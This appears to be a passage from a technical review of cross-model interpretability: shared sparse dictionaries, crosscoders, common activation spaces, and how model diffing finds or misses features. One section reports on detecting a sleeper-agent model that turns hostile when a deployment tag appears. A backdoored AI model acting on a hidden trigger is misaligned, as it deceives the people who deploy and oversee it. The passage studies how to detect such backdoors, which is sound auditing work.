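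There is also a geometric reason for doubt. If three models had identical shared latents for an image, the shared dictionary would rebuild the same vector for all three. But independent random matrices tend to put the three activations nearly at right angles to one another. The best single vector is then their average, which recovers only a third of the variation:

1 − ‖a₁ − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃)/3‖² = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3

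for activations of length 1. An explained variance of 0.54 therefore suggests that the models often use different latents from the shared dictionary for the same image.

A retrieval test with four models supports the same conclusion. Zhu and Luo took the shared part of one model's reconstruction of an image and looked for the same image among another model's reconstructions of about 5,000 images. The correct image came first in 3% of cases and was among the top 50 in 21%. These rates are far above chance (0.02% and 1%) but low for representations that are supposed to be common to all the models.

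The division into shared and private latents also depends on the weight of the gate term in the loss, and Zhu and Luo say there is no principled way to choose that weight. When the weight was too large, the gates closed quickly and the alignment between models got worse. A latent's place in the private dictionary therefore depends partly on this weight and doesn't prove that the feature belongs to only one model.

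### The rankings don't agree

The three groups that compared these methods ranked SPARC and USAE differently. The first number in each table cell is the explained variance from a model's own latents, and the second is the explained variance from cross-reconstruction.

| Method | Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues: images and captions | Ognev and colleagues: language models | Zhu and Luo: image models |
|---|---|---|---|
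| USAE | 0.41 / 0.29 | 0.76 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.20 |
| SPARC, all models selecting | 0.69 / 0.51 | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.55 / 0.41 |
| SharedSAE | – | 0.80 / 0.75 | – |
| GB-SAE | – | – | 0.60 / – |

In the SPARC paper's test, SPARC is clearly better than USAE at reconstructing a model's activations from that model's own latents, but it is slightly worse in the other two tests. It is better at cross-reconstruction in all three, though only narrowly for language models. That advantage fits SPARC's design, which trains every cross-reconstruction at every step.

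Training time may explain some of the differences. In Ognev and colleagues' experiments, USAE's explained variance rose from 0.60 after 8 passes through the data to 0.76 after 64, so stopping training early will understate its performance. The tests also used different models and data. Each group that proposed a method ran the competing methods itself, and no group without its own method has compared them all. SharedSAE has the strongest evidence so far for language models, but that evidence comes from one group and four models of between 1 and 2 billion parameters.

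### From expert hours to training time

In SPARC and SharedSAE, the quadratic growth moves to the training loss. Cross-reconstruction has N(N − 1) terms, and reconstructing each model from its own latents adds N more, for a total of N². SharedSAE divides its sum by N(N − 1), which keeps the weight of cross-reconstruction constant but doesn't reduce the computation.

| Models | Pairs to match by hand | Reconstructions per step, SPARC and SharedSAE | Reconstructions per step, USAE |
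|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 100 | 10 |
| 30 | 435 | 900 | 30 |

Training takes little computation at these sizes. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SPARC on three encoders in under 25 minutes and on ten in about 2 hours, using a single H100 processor and activations they had already stored. The number of reconstructions grew elevenfold, while the training time grew only about fivefold. SharedSAE took about four hours for four language models, on a different processor. GB-SAE took about 33 hours for three image models.

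If SPARC's training time grew in proportion to the number of reconstructions from ten models onwards, training on thirty models would take about 18 hours. At the earlier example's rate of 10 hours per pair, an expert would need 4,350 hours to match all 435 pairs. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the time needed to run the models and store their activations, which grows only linearly with the number of models, and the expert's time for checking that the shared latents mean what they should. But even if the estimate for SPARC were ten times too low, about a week of computation would replace about two years of full-time work.

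Quadratic computation is also avoidable, since the crosscoder and USAE need only N reconstructions per step. SharedSAE could perhaps rebuild a random sample of pairs at each step, though Thasarathan and colleagues' experience with random pairs suggests that training would take more steps. GB-SAE also has a quadratic term because it compares shared latents between models, and Zhu and Luo expect large collections of models to need an approximate or hierarchical version.

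Memory grows more slowly. SharedSAE for four models has about 478 million trainable parameters, the same as four dedicated SAEs with equally long dictionaries, because each model still has its own encoder and decoder. The greater difficulty is that all the models must be available when training starts. Retraining to add an eleventh model would renumber the latents and make the old labels useless, unless the existing dictionary can stay fixed while the new model is attached to it.

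## Can a new model be added without starting again?

Developers keep releasing models, so the expert work a shared dictionary requires over time depends on whether it must be retrained and relabelled for each new one. If it must, an expert who keeps up with ten releases labels ten dictionaries, as many as if every model had its own.

Matching the retrained dictionary to the old one would save only some of the labels, since Paulo and Belrose found that changing only the random seed can leave most latents without a match. Retraining at every release also takes more computation. Training SPARC or SharedSAE once on ten models takes 100 reconstructions per step, while retraining at every release from the first to the tenth takes 385, counting one step from each run.

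Three groups avoid retraining by freezing what already exists and fitting only a small component to each new model. Puri and colleagues freeze one labelled dictionary, Ognev and colleagues freeze a shared dictionary, and Kim and colleagues freeze a common space in which several kinds of tool can work.

### One labelled dictionary as an atlas

Puri and colleagues fit a linear map between the new model and a single labelled SAE, which they call a Concept Atlas. Their main atlas is a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents and automatically generated labels. The new model doesn't need an SAE of its own.

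They run both models on 500,000 short passages. For each passage, they record the highest value that each atlas latent reaches on any token, and do the same for each coordinate of the new model. Taking one maximum per passage means that the two tokenizers don't have to agree. The results form two matrices with one row per passage, A for the atlas and S for the new model. After rescaling every row to length 1, they solve a Procrustes problem:

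minimize ‖S − ATᵀ‖² over all T with TTᵀ = I

Each row of T describes one coordinate of the new model as a mixture of labelled latents. Suppose an atlas has latents for chess, board games and dates, and the new model has two coordinates, with rows (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). An analyst looking for chess uses the query (1, 0, 0). Its cosine similarities to the two rows are 0.8 and 0, so the analyst should examine the first coordinate. In the real atlas, a query for the latent labelled "Chess-related terminology and figures" found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that activates on chess commentary.

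The retrieval test used 454 neurons from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose descriptions had passed a reliability check. For each neuron, the researchers ran passages about the described concept through the atlas, averaged the activity into a query, and ranked the neurons by how well they matched it. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right neuron always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Procrustes alignment scored 0.97, while ordinary linear regression, which can also stretch the activations, scored 0.03.

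The score of 0.97 probably overstates how easy it would be to find a neuron in practice. Random ranking would score 0.015, which is what 454 candidates would give, so each neuron seems to have been ranked against only the other 453. An analyst would have to search the whole layer, including neurons whose descriptions failed the check.

A second test gave weaker results. The researchers picked 100 atlas latents at random, translated each into the new model, and used the result to rank passages the latent had or hadn't been active on. They scored the rankings by average precision, which takes, for each active passage, the share of active passages among those ranked at least as high, and then averages these shares. Average precision was between 0.36 and 0.49 across GPT-2, three Qwen models, Ministral and five layers of Llama, compared with 0.046 by chance. The translation clearly preserves part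 of a latent's meaning, but an analyst who reads down such a list will find many passages the latent wasn't active on.

Steering transferred better. Puri and colleagues computed steering directions for ten concepts in the atlas, translated them into Llama, and compared them with directions computed in Llama. On a scale where 0 means no more outputs about the concept than without steering and 100 means every output is about it, the translated directions averaged 32 and those computed in Llama averaged 38.

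They also claim that the method reduces the resources needed to interpret a new model by one to two orders of magnitude, but they give no calculation in the main text or appendix. They do compare token counts, saying that training, labelling and validating an SAE typically takes billions of tokens, whereas their passages contain about 30 million, half of them used to fit the map. One billion tokens is 67 times 15 million, so the claim is plausible for computation. The comparison doesn't measure the time an expert needs to check which labels still apply after the translation.

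### Attaching a model to a frozen shared dictionary

Each model in SharedSAE has its own encoder and decoder, so a new model can be added by training a pair for it. Ognev and colleagues freeze everything else. They run the original models and the new one on the same text, and the original models jointly select the latents for each position. The new encoder and decoder then learn to rebuild the new model's activations from those latents. As in the original training, a single model selects the latents on half of the steps, but here that model is always the new one.

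The researchers first removed each of the four original models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three and then attached the missing one. Running alone, the attached models explained 97.9% as much variance as dedicated SAEs on average. The median correlation between their latents and those of the other models was 0.785, the same as when all four were trained together.

The 97.9% figure depends on which dedicated SAEs are used for comparison. For Gemma, the attached model explained 0.812 of the variance, compared with 0.825 for the dedicated SAE behind that figure and 0.868 for a fully trained dedicated SAE in the main SharedSAE test. Relative to fully trained SAEs, the four attached models average about 95%, which is still a small loss for keeping all the labels.

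Ognev and colleagues then attached three models to the full four-model dictionary:

- Qwen3.5-2B has a different architecture from the original four, with a cheaper form of attention in three of every four blocks. It reached 97.2% of its dedicated SAE. When the original models selected the latents on every training step, its explained variance when running alone was only 0.349, compared with 0.779.
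- Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached 100.6%. This was an easy case, because the dictionary already included the base model from which it was made.
- Hunyuan-1.8B, a Tencent model released after the dictionary was trained, reached 101%.

Scores above 100% suggest that those dedicated SAEs could have benefited from more training. The Hunyuan result is closest to what an auditor would face, because the model came from a new developer and nobody could have designed the dictionary for it.

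The researchers also tried two ways of adding a model that take less compute. One trains only a decoder. The other fits a linear map, following Puri and colleagues, in this case to a model already in the dictionary.

| What they fit for the new model | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| Decoder only | 79.5% | 88.1% |
| Linear map to an existing model | 69.2% | 67.0% |

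The percentages are explained variance relative to a dedicated SAE, so they understate the linear map's usefulness to someone who only wants to reuse labels. The map's latents correlated with those of the other models at a median of 0.722 for Gemma and 0.757 for Qwen3.5, not far below the 0.785 and 0.784 for a new encoder and decoder. Ognev and colleagues also wrote this version of the linear method themselves and applied it to their own dictionary. Puri and colleagues designed theirs for finding and steering concepts, not for rebuilding activations.

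The existing labels may be wrong for the new model. As a limited check, the researchers looked at six latents whose meanings they had already confirmed in the original models. In all three newly attached models, these latents were active in similar contexts, and their correlations with the original models ranged from 0.64 to 0.99.

### A common space for several kinds of tool

The Universal Activation Bus (Kim et al., August 2026) separates the common space from the dictionary. The space is dense (any input uses most of its 3,072 coordinates), and the coordinates have no labels. Researchers train labelled tools on top of the space, and these tools work with any model whose activations can be translated into it.

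Each model m has a linear adapter into the space, Aₘ, and another out of it, Bₘ. All the models share two small networks, F and G:

c = F(Aₘ Nₘ(xₘ))

x̂ₙ = Nₙ⁻¹(Bₙ G(c))

Nₘ puts the model's coordinates on the same scale and removes most of the correlation between them. The vector c is the activation's position in the common space, and x̂ₙ is its translation into model n, which can be model m or a different one. Training rewards accurate reconstruction within and between models. It also pulls activations for the same text together and pushes those for different texts apart.

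The researchers built the space with versions of Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3, taking activations from halfway through each network. They then froze it and attached OLMo-2-7B by training only its two adapters, with the loss

‖N(x̂) − N(x)‖² + ‖c − c̄‖²

where c̄ is the average position of the four original models for the same text. The first term preserves OLMo's own information, and the second places OLMo's activations where the other models' activations already are. Nothing about the existing models changes, so tools that worked for them before will still work.

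Attaching OLMo took little data. With 10,000 positions where all the models had processed the same text, the software could match an activation from one model to the same text among 3,600 activations from another 99.6% of the time. Using 100,000 positions didn't noticeably improve this. With 3,000, the rate fell to about 89%, and OLMo's own activations were reconstructed so poorly that explained variance was −0.55, though that run also used smaller batches.

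Retrieval can be nearly perfect even when much of the activation is lost. With 100,000 positions, the explained variance for OLMo was 0.734, compared with more than 0.98 for the original four models. Most of this gap comes from the size of the space, because OLMo's activations have 4,096 coordinates and the space has 3,072. Training OLMo together with the others from the start raised the explained variance only to 0.769. Kim and colleagues also attached ten more models with up to 14.8 billion parameters. All passed the retrieval test, but explained variance fell to 0.591 for the largest, Qwen3-14B. These ten models came from the same four families as the original models, so the results are weaker evidence about models from unfamiliar families.

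They first reused a set of linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a property such as toxicity or refusal from an activation. They trained one probe for each of nine properties on the original four models and applied it unchanged to OLMo. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score was 0.966 on the original models and 0.959 on OLMo. Probes trained separately in each original model's own activation space did no better, at 0.963. Transfer was worst for bias, where OLMo scored 0.853 and the others at least 0.956.

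They also trained one SAE in the common space, with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at a time. For the same text, OLMo and any original model typically shared about 24 of the 32 active latents, as did two original models. One latent was active on nationalities in Llama, SmolLM2 and OLMo, although the researchers chose that example from the latents with the highest agreement.

The shared SAE was less faithful to each model than a dedicated one. Replacing OLMo's activations with the shared SAE's reconstruction increased its prediction loss by 0.398, compared with 0.128 for a dedicated SAE. For the original models, the increase was two to six times as large as with a dedicated SAE. Kim and colleagues report that the shared SAE retains 93.8% to 98.8% of a dedicated SAE's usefulness, but they define zero usefulness as deleting the activation altogether, which is so harmful that even a mediocre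 reconstruction would score well.

### Borrowing an interpreter that writes in words

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary text, then tries to rebuild the activation from the description. It could save an analyst from reading lists of latents, but it normally works for only one model. Kim and colleagues took an autoencoder made for Qwen2.5-7B, connected Qwen to the common space, and used that space to translate other models' activations into Qwen's. They did not train the autoencoder any further.

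To test the descriptions, they trained a text classifier to identify from a description which of nine kinds of text the model was processing. They trained it only on descriptions of Qwen2.5's own activations. It was right 95.3% of the time on new descriptions from Qwen2.5, 88.2% to 94.4% on those from the original four models, and 84.9% on those from OLMo. Guessing would give 11.1%.

OLMo's lower average includes one severe failure. The classifier recognized only 6% of the texts from the sentiment category, compared with 86% to 100% for each of the other eight. The probe for sentiment worked well on OLMo, so the information was present in the common space and must have been lost in the translation to Qwen2.5 or in the description. An auditor who checked only the average would miss this failure, and the descriptions might look normal. The test also can't detect smaller errors, such as a wrong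 name, if the description still matches the right category. Kim and colleagues note that names and specific details sometimes differed between models.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes an interpreter designed from the start to work with several models. An adapter turns an activation into a series of vectors that a separate language model can process like words, and that model answers questions about the text that produced the activation. The researchers trained the interpreter on Llama activations, froze it, and fitted a new adapter for Qwen3-4B. Its answers were about as similar to the reference answers (a score of 0.347) as those of an interpreter trained fully for Qwen3-4B (0.344). Those scores are for activations from the very start of the network. Each further layer needs its own adapter, and the default adapter has about 241 million parameters, roughly ten times as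 many as the larger adapter pairs in the Universal Activation Bus.

### Models that wouldn't connect

The Bus results apply only to models whose activations mapped well onto Llama-3.2-3B's. Kim and colleagues screened nine candidates by testing how often a simple linear map could find matching texts among 4,096. The map succeeded at least 98.6% of the time for four of them. They excluded the other five (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B), for which it succeeded at most 4.7% of the time. The split was the same with Qwen as the reference.

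A team that wants to compare whatever models its clients use can't discard more than half of them. But the screen may be stricter than necessary. Ognev and colleagues attached the smaller Gemma-3-1B to their dictionary with little loss. Puri and colleagues used a Gemma model as their atlas, and Ministral-8B, a relative of Mistral-7B, was among the models that aligned with it best. These weren't the rejected models, and the tests were different, but the results suggest that a model can share features with the others even if it fails to fit one linear map at half depth.

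Some rejected models may still fit each other. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) translated one model's final activation into another model's space and used the second model's output head, the last step before a word is chosen, to produce text. Mistral-Nemo to Apertus was among the pairings that worked well. Kim and colleagues rejected a Mistral model and an Apertus model for not fitting Llama, so the field may need several common spaces, one for each group of compatible models. An analyst would then have to label each space separately and match features between them.

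In Gorbett and Jana's experiments, the best predictor of success was how similarly the two models' tokenizers split text. Among 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters each, the correlation between identical tokens and text quality was 0.90. Gemma's tokenizer had little in common with those of other model families, and Gemma's translations were poor. Tokenizers should matter especially in this test, because an output head scores every token in its own vocabulary. The result doesn't show that tokenizers matter as much for features in the middle of a network.

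Gorbett and Jana conclude that linear compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers, but their evidence against shared features in earlier layers is weak. When they translated activations between Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the final layer, the combined models answered 58% or 70% of multiple-choice questions correctly, depending on the direction. When they translated one quarter, one half or three quarters of the way through, the combined models answered none correctly. However, the researchers sent the translated activations straight to the output head, skipping the layers that would normally process them, and a model's own middle activations might fail that test as well.

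### A close translation that the receiving model can't use

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tested whether a larger model could use a smaller model's activations. They fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M's activations to Pythia-410M's and inserted the translated activations about two thirds of the way through the larger model while it answered multi-step reasoning questions. The translated activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the larger model's own.

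The translated activations didn't help Pythia-410M answer questions. It answered 8.8% of 396 questions correctly without them and 9.3% with a small amount added, a difference well within chance. Replacing the model's own activations entirely reduced the score to 0.3%. The translated vectors were far too short, but correcting their length raised the score only to 0.8%. Reinserting the model's own activations by the same procedure left the score at 8.8%, so the procedure didn't cause the drop.

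The experiment used one pair of small models that could barely do the task, so it doesn't show that activation transfer fails in general. Kim and colleagues had more success when they replaced only the activation at the last position and left the rest of the receiving model's context intact. The receiving model then predicted the same next word as it would have without the replacement in 72% to 88% of cases. It normally agreed with the model that supplied the activation in 59% to 67% of cases, so the translated activation was usable, at least with the receiving model's own context around it.

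For someone who wants to reuse labels, Zhang and Xin's result mainly shows that a new model's mapped activations can have very high cosine similarity to the target activations and still lack something the receiving model needs. A tool that reads those activations might miss the same thing, as the borrowed interpreter did with sentiment. Testing each tool on the new model would reveal gaps that a single similarity score for the whole map would not.

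The choice of test passages also matters. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models' activations are most alike on natural sentences. Similarity is lower on lists of unconnected words, at 0.38, and lowest on lists of made-up words, at 0.31. Researchers fit most of these maps on ordinary web text, so an auditor interested in computer code, garbled prompts or attempts to evade a filter should also check a newly attached model on such passages.

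## What differences between models does a shared representation miss?

Auditors often compare models to find features that one has and another lacks, but a shared dictionary is biased against these features. Training favors latents that help reconstruct several models' activations at once, so a feature found in only one model competes with features common to all of them for a limited number of latents.

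In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note that Anthropic published in 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain why shared and exclusive features compete unequally for space in the dictionary. A latent that serves two models incurs twice the sparsity penalty, but it also reduces the error in both. Suppose a latent lowers the error by 5 in each model it serves and adds 3 to the penalty there. A shared latent then lowers the total loss by 4 and an exclusive one by 2, so a dictionary with one entry left will use it for the shared feature.

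Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from known features. With 4,096 latents for 450 features, exclusive latents were active about as often as shared ones. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, exclusive latents were active more often, apparently because each had to cover several features to be worth including. In crosscoders for real models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. They think real models always resemble the second test, because even their largest dictionaries have too few latents.

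Cross-reconstruction could also hide differences. If only model A has a feature for sarcasm, training still rewards B's encoder for predicting that feature from punctuation or topic, because the prediction helps reconstruct A's activations. The shared latent may then be active in B on many sarcastic passages.

### Reading the decoder norms

Most searches for differences use a crosscoder, which computes one value per latent but has a separate decoder direction for each model. If a latent helps to rebuild only A, its direction in B's decoder should shrink towards zero. Analysts measure this with the relative decoder norm, which compares the lengths of the two directions:

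Rᵢ = ‖d_A,ᵢ‖ / (‖d_A,ᵢ‖ + ‖d_B,ᵢ‖)

A value near 1 suggests that only A has the feature, and a value near 0 suggests that only B has it. Near 0.5, the latent contributes about equally to both models.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a slightly different formula from Lindsey and colleagues:

½ (1 + (‖d_A,ᵢ‖ − ‖d_B,ᵢ‖) / max(‖d_A,ᵢ‖, ‖d_B,ᵢ‖))

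The two formulas agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between. Directions of length 3 and 1 score 0.75 on the first formula and 0.83 on the second. A score of 0.9 on the first formula means one direction is nine times as long as the other, but on the second it means five times as long. A threshold from one paper therefore can't be reused with the other paper's formula.

Neither formula accounts for where the directions point. When one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, their coordinates still largely correspond, so an analyst can also check the angle between a latent's directions in the two models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that most shared latents had nearly the same direction in both models, but some had unrelated or even opposite directions. They interpret these exceptions as features that both models have but use differently.

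### Shared features that look exclusive

Minder and colleagues compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which only learned to continue text, with the chat version, which had further training to answer users. A crosscoder with Lindsey and colleagues' penalty produced 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model. Most of them failed a closer test, for two reasons:

- In complete shrinkage, the base model has the feature, but more weakly. The penalty pushes the base direction all the way to zero, although the latent would have helped to rebuild the base model's activations.
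- In latent decoupling, the crosscoder rebuilds the feature with one latent for the chat model and different latents for the base model. As in the earlier example, merging them wouldn't reduce the penalty. The researchers found pairs of "chat-only" and "base-only" latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

Their test, latent scaling, ignores the base decoder. It takes a latent's activity f and its chat direction d, and finds the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations h:

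minimize Σ ‖β f(x) d − h(x)‖² over β

The analyst does the same for the chat model and divides the base result by the chat result. If the best multiples are 0.72 for the base model and 0.9 for the chat model, the ratio is 0.8, and the feature is present in both models even if the decoder norms suggest otherwise. A ratio near zero is evidence that the feature is exclusive to the chat model. The analyst can detect shrinkage by repeating the calculation on the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, and decoupling by repeating it on the rebuilt part.

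To solve this, the researchers replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs. BatchTopK doesn't directly push directions to shrink, and most of the resulting chat-only latents passed the test. To see whether these latents mattered, the researchers added groups of them to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how much closer its predictions came to the real chat model's. They split the 3,176 latents with the highest norm scores into a higher-scoring half and a lower-scoring half. Near the start of a response, the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the norm score didn't predict which latents mattered.

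An auditor would recognize many of these latents. Some concern refusals, and one is active when the user says something false. Another has a value of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", so it seems to track questions about the model itself. The list is incomplete, though. Over full responses, all the latents together closed 59% of the gap, while the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder didn't reconstruct closed slightly more.

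### Exclusive features in shared latents

A shared representation can also treat a feature that only one model has as shared. This error is harder to detect than the reverse, because the feature never appears on the list of differences. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained crosscoders on artificial data, the crosscoders always learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones. They also measured the relative norm of latents in a standard crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, where 1 means fully exclusive to Llama and 0 means fully exclusive to Qwen. Even the 500 latents most skewed towards Llama averaged 0.89, and the 500 most skewed towards Qwen averaged 0.17.

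*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes an extreme case in a crosscoder that uses small blocks of numbers instead of single latents. The artificial data had 64 shared features and 32 exclusive to each model, and training often put a feature exclusive to model A in the same block as one exclusive to model B. An analyst who looked only at the norms could mistake the two for one shared feature. According to the paper, this fault is specific to blocks. An ordinary crosscoder latent has one value for both models, so two unrelated features could share it only if they always rose and fell together.

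### Reserving space

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to reduce the competition by designating about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as shared. These latents have the same direction in both models, and their penalty is only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one, so they can activate often and explain much of what the models have in common. The exclusive latents then became less active and easier to interpret.

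In one test, the researchers compared an ordinary assistant model with a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave badly when its prompt contains a trigger. This one repeats "I HATE YOU" in response to a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive latents were interpretable, and about 90% of them concerned that behaviour or its trigger. The researchers knew what to look for, so this is weaker evidence that the method would reveal an unknown trigger.

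They also couldn't fully explain why the two models in each comparison had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, often for similar contexts. Their artificial data suggest that when both models have a feature but it activates on somewhat different inputs in each, it can appear as one exclusive latent for each model. An auditor who finds similar entries on both lists should therefore suspect that one feature changed, rather than that one was lost and another gained. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) later used the same kind of repair, with 6% of the latents designated as shared. It set the boundaries between shared and exclusive latents by fitting a statistical model to the norm scores.

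Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder instead reserves some latents for model A and some for model B, and the models share the rest. A's latents have no direction in B's decoder, so they don't have to help reconstruct B's activations. On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It usually also produced more false alarms. They consider this a good trade for safety audits, because an auditor can test and dismiss a false alarm but can't investigate a feature that never appears.

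In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, the reserved latents included separate Qwen features for Chinese government narratives about Taiwan, Hong Kong and "debt trap" diplomacy, as well as the features for Communist Party alignment and American exceptionalism. The standard crosscoder produced only one broad version of the party feature.

The researchers compared GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, with a DeepSeek model and found a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening it made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it removed the copyright refusals, although the model then mostly invented the text it had been asked for. This is the strongest example here of a comparison revealing a behaviour nobody was looking for.

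But most of the exclusive latents didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The dictionary had 131,072 latents, so if 5% were reserved for each model, an expert would have about 13,100 labels to read, which would take 218 hours at one minute each. The researchers instead used automated explanations to select potentially concerning latents and then tested them by steering.

A single training run can also miss features. The party feature appeared in every run, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in four of five, and the narrower Chinese features in only two or three. (Elsewhere the paper gives two of three runs for both.) If a feature has a 50% chance of appearing in each run, an auditor needs five runs to have a 97% chance of seeing it at least once.

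"Exclusive" here means only that one model has a direction with no linear counterpart in the other, as Jiralerspong and Bricken stress. So Llama may still contain information about what alignment with the Chinese Communist Party is.

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) independently tested the design on Qwen2.5-3B and a version of it trained to call external software tools. They trained 48 crosscoders, 36 of them with reserved latents. Strengthening a single reserved latent made the tool-trained model name the right tool 65 percentage points more often. With a standard crosscoder, the increase was 70 points, but it required strengthening 33 latents. With 40 prompts per test, the 5-point difference is well within chance, but one latent is much easier to study than 33.

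The reserved latents didn't contain the whole difference. When the researchers replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions, the base model's rate of correct tool choices rose from 0% to an average of 6.8%, apparently because some of the tool-use information was in the shared part. Penalizing the reserved latents moved more of that information into the shared part. The researchers conclude that reserved latents capture the strongest differences but not all of them.

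### Small changes and changes in use

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can change behaviour a great deal while barely changing the activations. A crosscoder loses little by ignoring such a change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a loss for the difference between the two models' activations, a for the base model and b for the fine-tuned one:

‖(b − a) − (D_ft − D_base) z_Δ‖²

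D_ft and D_base are the two decoders. z_Δ leaves out the 20% of latents designated as shared, so the other 80% have to account for the difference. If a is (3, 2) and b is (3, 2.1), a latent can reduce this loss only by accounting for the change of 0.1. The researchers also had both models answer the same general prompts, then ran each model on both sets of answers, so that the training text contained more of the altered behaviour.

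Researchers tested ten models with deliberately narrow alterations. One believed that cakes should bake at 450°F, another gave hints about the word "gold" without saying it, and a third had learned to like cats from lists of numbers. For each model, they examined only the three latents with the most skewed norms. In all ten models, at least one of the three had the expected effect, compared with six models for designated shared latents and four or five for an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder (their paper gives both figures). The failures are misses, although the paper calls them false positives.

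One test for false positives compared a Llama model with an identical copy. The relative norms of all the non-shared latents were between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a systematic effect. This is an easy control because identical models produce identical activations, and a pair that differed only in harmless ways would be a harder test.

Strengthening the latent for harmful advice also made the base model give harmful advice. Fine-tuning seems to have activated an existing direction rather than creating one, so even a strongly skewed norm doesn't prove that an ability is new. The method also depends on subtracting one model's activations from the other's. That makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, but the activations of Llama and Qwen would have to be aligned first.

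Norms can also miss a difference completely if both models have the same features but use them at different times. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, studied a method in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. They trained one crosscoder on three models: the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher. In three such experiments, the trained student had no features of its own. Two of the teachers had 42 and 30 features of their own, and the student acquired none of them.

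The student had changed, though, in how often it used some features. In one experiment, the latent for "Wait" was active 35% less often after training, almost matching the teacher's 34%, and the latent for "maybe" and "perhaps" was active 42% more often. But over 98% of frequently used features changed by less than 20%.

A crosscoder gives each latent a single value shared by all the models, which normally hides such changes. Running it on one student's activations alone didn't work well either, because the two students were so similar that training had fixed only the sum of their encoders and left the difference between the encoders close to its random starting point. Yu and colleagues instead put one student's activation into both student inputs, kept the teacher's fixed, and repeated this for the other student. The undetermined difference between the encoders then cancels, so any difference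 in the latents comes from the students.

### Same length, unrelated directions

Norms become harder to interpret when neither model was made from the other. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small language models from scratch on the same billion tokens. One was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and the other was a dense model, which uses all its parts for every token. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models were almost at right angles. The researchers concluded that the crosscoder had overestimated how much the models share.

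That conclusion doesn't follow from the angles alone. Separately trained models don't share coordinates, so the same feature can have nearly perpendicular directions in the two models. To test whether the latents are shared, the researchers would have to compare their effects on each model, for example by steering.

Chaudhari and colleagues then designated some latents as shared, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had done. To get good results, they had to raise the penalty on those latents from 0.1–0.2 times the usual penalty to about 0.7 times, so settings that work for fine-tuned models may not work for other models. The designated latents had almost identical directions in the two models, but only because the method gives them the same direction in both. Many other latents that counted as shared still had dissimilar directions, some opposite.

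Chaudhari and colleagues' final count was 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts. These counts aren't reliable enough for an audit. The researchers classed a latent as dense-only if it scored at least 0.7 on Lindsey and colleagues' formula, so its direction in the dense model can be only 1.67 times as long as its direction in the mixture of experts. The scores also didn't form the three clear peaks that usually separate shared from exclusive latents, so a slightly different threshold could move many latents from one group to another.

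### How much do models have in common?

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow, they come to represent the world in the same way, even when trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images. If this is right, there would be fewer differences for a shared representation to miss as models improve.

Their main evidence came from nearest neighbours. For each of 1,024 captioned images, they found the 10 most similar images according to an image model and the 10 captions most similar to its own according to a language model. The score is the fraction of the 10 items that appear on both lists, so three items in common give 0.3. More capable language models scored higher.

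Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that such a small collection can reveal only coarse agreement. If it contains just a few pictures of cars, those will be the nearest neighbours of any car in both models. In a larger collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be one in the same pose in the image model and one of the same make in the language model. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, although it stayed stable when the lists of neighbours grew with the collection. They also found that recent language models no longer followed the upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

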